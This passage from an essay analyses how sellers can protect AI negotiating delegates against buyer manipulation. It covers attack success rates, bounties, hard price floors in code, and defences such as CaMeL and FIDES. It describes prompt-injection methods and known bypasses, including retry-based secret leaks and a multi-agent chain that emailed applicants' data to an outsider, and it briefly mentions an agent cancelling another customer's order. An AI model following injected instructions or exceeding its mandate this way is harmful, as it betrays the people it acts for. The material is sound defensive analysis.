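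How far this applies to AI delegates depends on how similar the copies are. Sellers can give their delegates different instructions, but many of the delegates will use the same few models. In the competition described earlier, one participant's group of nearly identical attacks worked on 9 of the 13 models. Dziemian and colleagues caution that this result may overstate how readily attacks transfer, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others. But buyers can also adapt attacks from one model to another.

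Shared flaws also change the risk for a seller who uses one delegate for 1,000 listings. Suppose q is 2%. If each listing fails independently, she should expect about 20 bad sales and a loss of about $800,000. If all the listings share one flaw, and there is a 2% chance that a buyer finds it and exploits it in every listing, she will most likely lose nothing but could lose $40 million. The expected price is 109.2 in both cases, so she cannot use it to decide how much money to hold in reserve.

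Schechter and Smith recommend varying defences between systems, because a thief who has broken one system runs little extra risk by attacking others with identical defences. They also recommend sharing information about attacks, and cite a study of household burglaries which found that homes with signs that the occupants would report a burglary were less likely to be robbed. Similarly, a seller who reports a manipulation to the model's developer increases r for every buyer who might use it, and a reputation for reporting may lead those buyers to choose another seller. Another proposal is to let thieves break into closely monitored decoy systems, so that defenders can discover new methods early. A marketplace could do the same with decoy listings.

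### Beliefs about robustness

A buyer decides whether to search for a successful attack based on what he believes about the delegate, so even a false belief can protect the seller. Suppose each attempt costs him $1,000 and at first has a 4.7% chance of success, as in the simple model of Opus 4.5. If he knows this, he expects his first attempt to gain him $1,880 before costs, so he starts searching, and the seller's expected price is $92,000. If he instead reads that attacks succeed on average only 0.5% of the time, he expects to gain only $200 per attempt before costs, so he pays $110,000 without searching. The low published average is worth $18,000 to the seller.

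This protection is fragile. If attempts take almost no time or money, he has a reason to try even at the 0.5% figure, and he can soon learn that it is too low. One widely reported success could also persuade many other buyers to search. Schechter's example is the software company Oracle, which heavily promoted its products as "unbreakable", and people then reported new vulnerabilities in them.

Publishing a more informative measure could have the opposite effect. The success rates for Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts help sellers judge the risk, but buyers can also learn from them that persistence improves their chances. Sellers still have little reason to ignore the figures, since a determined buyer can discover the same thing by trying.

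A low average is more dangerous if the seller believes it. She may think the delegate is almost unbreakable and raise its limit from 110 to 118. If it then breaks and sells at 70, she falls 48 short of her limit instead of 40. The higher limit also gives the buyer more reason to search. In the simple model, a buyer who must spend $2,000 per attempt would pay 110 without trying to break the delegate. With the limit at 118, he makes up to four attempts and succeeds 17% of the time, so the expected price is 109.9, slightly less than she would have received with the lower limit.

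Raising the limit from 110 to 118 does more damage if the seller relies on a threat to turn away anyone caught cheating. The threat puts the buyer's gain from an honest purchase at risk, and the higher limit cuts that gain from 10 to 2. If she notices every failed attempt, he needs only a 4% chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile, down from 20%. Suppose his actual chance is 10%. He would have paid 110, but at the higher limit he tries to manipulate the delegate. Nine times in ten, she has to refuse the sale and keep an item worth 60 to her. The rest of the time she gets 70, so her average outcome is 61.

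However, a higher limit does not always make her worse off. If messages are so cheap that the buyer would search to the end anyway, his chance of success is 63% at either limit. Her expected price is then 87.8 with a limit of 118 and 84.8 with a limit of 110. Both are below the 90 she would get in person, so she would do better not to use the delegate.

A delegate's developer or owner could give buyers a better reason to believe it is robust by paying people to break it. The security company RSA offered rewards of up to $200,000 to anyone who broke the keys of its encryption system. Schechter suggests that a developer offer a fixed reward for each new vulnerability and keep repairing them until the reports stop. The developer can then claim that breaking the system costs at least as much as the reward, because anyone who could do it for less would have collected the reward. A seller could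 similarly offer a reward for any message that makes a copy of her delegate sell below 110.

The size of the reward matters, since a message worth $200,000 to a dishonest buyer may never be reported for $10,000. Schechter's method also assumes that the developer can repair each flaw. Retraining a language model against one manipulation may leave many variations that still work, so the reports might never stop. Anthropic was still setting up a public bounty for Claude Opus 5 when it published the model's system card. For earlier models, it had reported results from bounties in which participants attacked its latest model directly.

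## Limits enforced outside the model

A test or a bounty can only estimate how hard a delegate is to break. For a rule as simple as "never sell below 110", the seller can avoid relying on that estimate by taking the final decision away from the model. The model still talks to the buyer and proposes a sale, but a separate program compares the price with 110 and refuses anything lower. Even if the buyer convinces the model that 70 is fair or that he is the seller's manager, the program still refuses a sale at 70 because it checks only the price.

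The delegate meets the strict worst-case standard for this one kind of failure. No message leads to a sale below 110, and the seller can know this without testing any messages. She must ensure that the delegate cannot change the limit or complete a sale another way. The program must also check what the buyer actually pays, in the right currency and for the right item. It must cover everything of value the delegate can give away, since a sale at 110 followed by a refund of 40 is really a sale at 70.

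### Where to set the floor

Suppose the seller tells her delegate to hold out for 110, but the program allows any price down to a floor F. If a manipulated delegate always falls to the floor, the expected price is

110 − (110 − F) × q,

where q is again the probability that the buyer succeeds. The table below uses the 63% success rate reported for Claude Opus 4.5 within 100 attempts.

| Floor in the program | Guaranteed price | Expected price if q is 63% | Buyer's gain from manipulation |
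|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 110 | 110.0 | 0 |
| 90 | 90 | 97.4 | 20 |
| 70 | 70 | 84.8 | 40 |

A floor of 110 commits the seller to 110 however weak the model is. If the floor is 70 and the model has discretion above it, she is guaranteed only 70, and anything more depends on the model. A floor of 90 guarantees her at least the 90 she would get in person.

A higher floor also gives the buyer less reason to search. In the simple model of Opus 4.5, a buyer who pays $1,000 per attempt finds searching worthwhile if the floor is $70,000. If the floor is $90,000, his first attempt has a 4.7% chance of gaining him $20,000. That chance is worth about $945, less than the price of the attempt, so he pays $110,000 without trying.

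The vending machine in OpenAI's office is a real parallel, since its $0.50 minimum was too low to protect the owner's profit. Wallace and colleagues call this the "minimum allowed price", which could mean either a check in the software or a rule in the agent's instructions. The test is also weak evidence that the minimum would have held, because GPT-Red's goal was to reach $0.50, not to go below it. A minimum price also couldn't have stopped GPT-Red from cancelling another customer's order.

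### CaMeL

Many mandates involve more than a price, so researchers have looked for ways to stop untrusted text from controlling any of an agent's actions. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison described an early proposal called the dual-LLM pattern. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools such as email, while a quarantined model reads untrusted material but has no tools. The privileged model can pass the quarantined model's answers to a tool but never reads them.

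Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in his design. Suppose a user asks for a document to go to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, but an attacker who has tampered with the notes can make it return a different one. The agent then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

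Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL in 2025 to fix this. It works as follows:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short computer program without seeing any untrusted data.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model when it needs to extract something from untrusted text.
3. The interpreter tags each piece of data with its source and with who may read it. Anything derived from untrusted data keeps the untrusted tag.
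4. Before the program uses a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. It might send the document to a known address but ask the user to approve an unknown one.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which of its existing branches the program follows, but cannot add new actions. The policies separately restrict which data each action may use. These protections assume that the user's request is trustworthy, the policies are right and the interpreter has no errors. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial request as one of the design's gaps.

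The seller herself must be the trusted user. Her software must treat the buyer's messages as untrusted data. If it passed them to the privileged model as a user's instructions, she would lose the protection.

A buyer also has an advantage that many attackers lack, because the action he wants is already in the plan. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, examined 144 task-attack pairs from AgentDojo's banking section. In 97 of them, the attack needed an action that the program for the user's task would never contain, so separating the plan from the data was generally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the program already contained the actions the attacker needed. Manipulating a seller's delegate resembles these 47 cases, since any program for selling an item includes a step that sells it. CaMeL's separation could stop the buyer from making the delegate email him private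 files, but the seller would still need a price check to prevent a sale at 70.

The program's price check should not rely on the quarantined model's report of the price, because a buyer who offers 70 might trick the model into reporting 115. The seller can solve this by charging the number the program checked, so a buyer who tricked the model would have to pay 115.

### CaMeL's costs and remaining weaknesses

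When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policy checks on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished. But it completed only 18 of 48 task runs (37.5%), about half as many as without the checks. They were comparing CaMeL with their own system, but another research group saw a similar drop with its system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 workplace-messaging tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. Many of the tasks required information flows that no secure policy would allow, so a more capable model would not recover all of the loss.

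CaMeL can also leak secrets. According to Garby and colleagues, its interpreter sits inside an ordinary loop that retries failed programs and does not track information flow. If a secret determines whether the policy blocks a program, each retry can reveal one bit of it, and an attacker who can keep triggering retries can learn the whole secret. A publicly announced limit of 110 is not secret, so retries cannot leak it.

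*CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises CaMeL's policies as "procedural and temporally local". A rule that checks one action at a time could approve a sale at 110 and later approve a refund of 40. The seller needs a rule about the whole sequence, such as one requiring that payments minus refunds never fall below 110. *CaMeLoT* proposes writing such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events.

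Agents that are each secure alone may become vulnerable when connected. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One retrieved job applications from a database in which the researchers had planted an instruction. A coordinating agent then included a summary of the applications in its request to the third agent. The third agent treated the planted instruction as part of its user's request and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. A seller would create the same weakness if one agent summarised the buyer's messages for another agent that closed the sale.

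In the researchers' benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and 0.0% with a new protocol that keeps untrusted data separate as it passes between agents. The 0.2% is an average, and the successful attack on the three agents shows that protecting each agent separately does not guarantee security in the worst case. The new protocol made the agents less useful, though only modestly so for the strongest models.

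### FIDES

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach with FIDES, which they developed at Microsoft. Every piece of data carries one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result gets the most restrictive labels of its parts. Before each action, a policy program checks the labels. For example, it may block any important action that the model chose after reading untrusted text.

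Under this policy, an agent that read a single untrusted email could do little afterwards. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the main model and lets a quarantined model answer narrow questions about it. For example, if a user wants the agent to schedule any meeting requested in her emails, the quarantined model can answer yes or no to whether an email requests one. A malicious email can make that answer wrong, but it cannot pass new instructions to the main model through a yes or no.

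The guarantee depends on correct labels and on trusted instructions and tool descriptions. For secrets, it covers only direct flows of data, so someone who watches which actions the agent takes may still infer something about the private data behind them. Costa and colleagues accepted this because a stricter standard would block too many ordinary actions.

In the researchers' AgentDojo tests without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged or that the policy permitted. They used only one standard kind of attack, so this result is weaker evidence of security than the reasoning behind the guarantee.

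The table below shows the share of ordinary tasks that each agent completed without an attack, using GPT-4o.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

GPT-4o is now old, and a better model reduces the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. But some of the loss is intentional, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

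The strictest version of FIDES would stop a seller's delegate from selling anything, because every sale follows a message from an untrusted buyer. The seller could instead have the quarantined model answer only whether the buyer accepts 110. If he tricks it into answering yes, he still buys the item for 110. She could also offer a short list, such as 110 now or 114 in three months. The buyer could then influence only which deal he gets, so any sale would be at least as good for her as the worst deal on the list.

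A developer can still set up such a system incorrectly. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of the company's software for building agents. By default, FIDES treats data as trusted if it comes from a tool the developer forgot to label.

### Exceptions and false facts

A fixed limit loses some good deals. Suppose one buyer in five can pay no more than 100, and the rest would pay 110. With a floor of 110, the seller makes no sale to the poorer buyers and keeps an item worth 60 to her, so she averages 100. This is still better than the 88 she would average by bargaining in person and settling at the midpoint each time.

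She could do better by letting the delegate sell at 90 to buyers who show that they cannot pay 110. If it judged every case correctly, her average would rise to 106. But the richer buyers can also try to get the lower price. If a share q of them succeed, her average is

0.8 × (110 − 20q) + 0.2 × 90 = 106 − 16q.

The exception is worthwhile only if q is below 37.5%. At the rates reported for Opus 4.5, she would average 100.6 against buyers with 10 attempts and 95.9 against buyers with 100 attempts. The program still guarantees her at least 90, but which buyers pay 110 once again depends on the model.

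She could try to keep the model out of this decision by writing the exception into the program, such as a rule that lowers the floor to 70 if an appraisal shows the market has fallen. The buyer would then have a reason to forge an appraisal, and the program would apply its rule correctly to a false fact. Garby and colleagues' system withstood all but two of 1,296 attacks in their own tests. In both failures, the user had told the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. No check on the source of data can distinguish a genuine file from a false one if the user has said to trust it.

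FIDES can support a more useful rule because its labels can list everyone who might have written a piece of data. The seller could allow only facts that the buyer could not have written or altered. An appraisal fetched from an independent appraiser might qualify, but a copy attached to the buyer's message would not. The buyer could still bribe the appraiser, but persuading the model would no longer help him.

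### Attempt caps and ending the talks

Software can also limit how often a buyer may try. A program can count messages exactly, but the count measures attempts only roughly, since one message may contain ten arguments and an honest buyer may need ten messages to ask about delivery. A cap on each buyer also fails if the buyer can return under another name. To prevent this, the seller can cap the total number of messages about the item from all buyers, after which the delegate stops negotiating and the listing becomes a form that accepts only 110. None of these caps limits how much a buyer can rehearse on a copy of the delegate.

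Another option is to end the talks when a detector flags manipulation. Software can make this threat more credible, because it gives the seller no chance to relent. But she loses money by carrying it out if she has no other buyer. She loses 10 by turning away a successful manipulator, who would have paid 70 for an item worth 60 to her, and 50 if a false alarm drives away someone who would have paid 110.

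Switching a suspicious buyer to the fixed-price form costs her much less. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the detector notices each failed attempt with probability d. A buyer who keeps trying succeeds before the switch with probability

p / (p + (1 − p) × d).

If p is 1% and d is 10%, this is about 9%, and the expected price is 106.3. Without a detector or a cap, he would eventually succeed. The switch hardly deters him from trying, because he can still buy at 110 afterwards. If the detector is a language model, he can also learn to evade it.

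### Human approval

Many systems prompt a person to approve an action that the rules would otherwise block. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* warns that routine human approval scales poorly and makes people less vigilant. Willison calls this problem user fatigue, in which people who see too many requests start approving all of them.

Requiring human approval can weaken a commitment even when the person approving is perfectly alert. Suppose the delegate must refer every offer below 110 to the seller, and the buyer offers 70. She would rather have 70 than keep an item worth 60 to her, and he knows that she can now accept. They are back to bargaining as they would in person, where she expects 90. Human approval has the same effect as giving a telephone to the directors in Schelling's example, who could not meet.

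The seller can avoid this by keeping only the power to refuse. She might review sales at 110 or above for signs of fraud, while the program rejects lower offers without telling her. Microsoft's software lets a developer choose whether to block an action that violates a rule or ask for approval. Asking for approval may suit an office assistant, but a seller who wants a commitment should block the action.

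### Undoing the sale in court

If a bad sale goes through, the seller may ask a court to reverse it. Courts in many countries can set aside a contract obtained by fraud. On this ground, a sale won with a forged message from the seller's manager would probably be easier to challenge than one won with a truthful plea of hardship that the delegate should have ignored. A buyer who fears a lawsuit might therefore use ordinary argument instead of forgery.

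Publishing the delegate's limit could strengthen the seller's case. In many legal systems, a buyer who knows that an agent has no authority to sell below 110 will struggle to enforce a sale at 70. But the seller still has to find the buyer and pay for the case, which might make sense for a loss of $40,000 but not for one of $40.

Legal reversal has the same weakness as human approval, because the seller can choose not to use it. If she cancels a sale at 70 and no one else wants the item, she keeps an item worth only 60 to her. A buyer who expects her to keep the 70, or to settle for slightly more, has little reason to fear a lawsuit. She has no such choice if a program blocks the sale.
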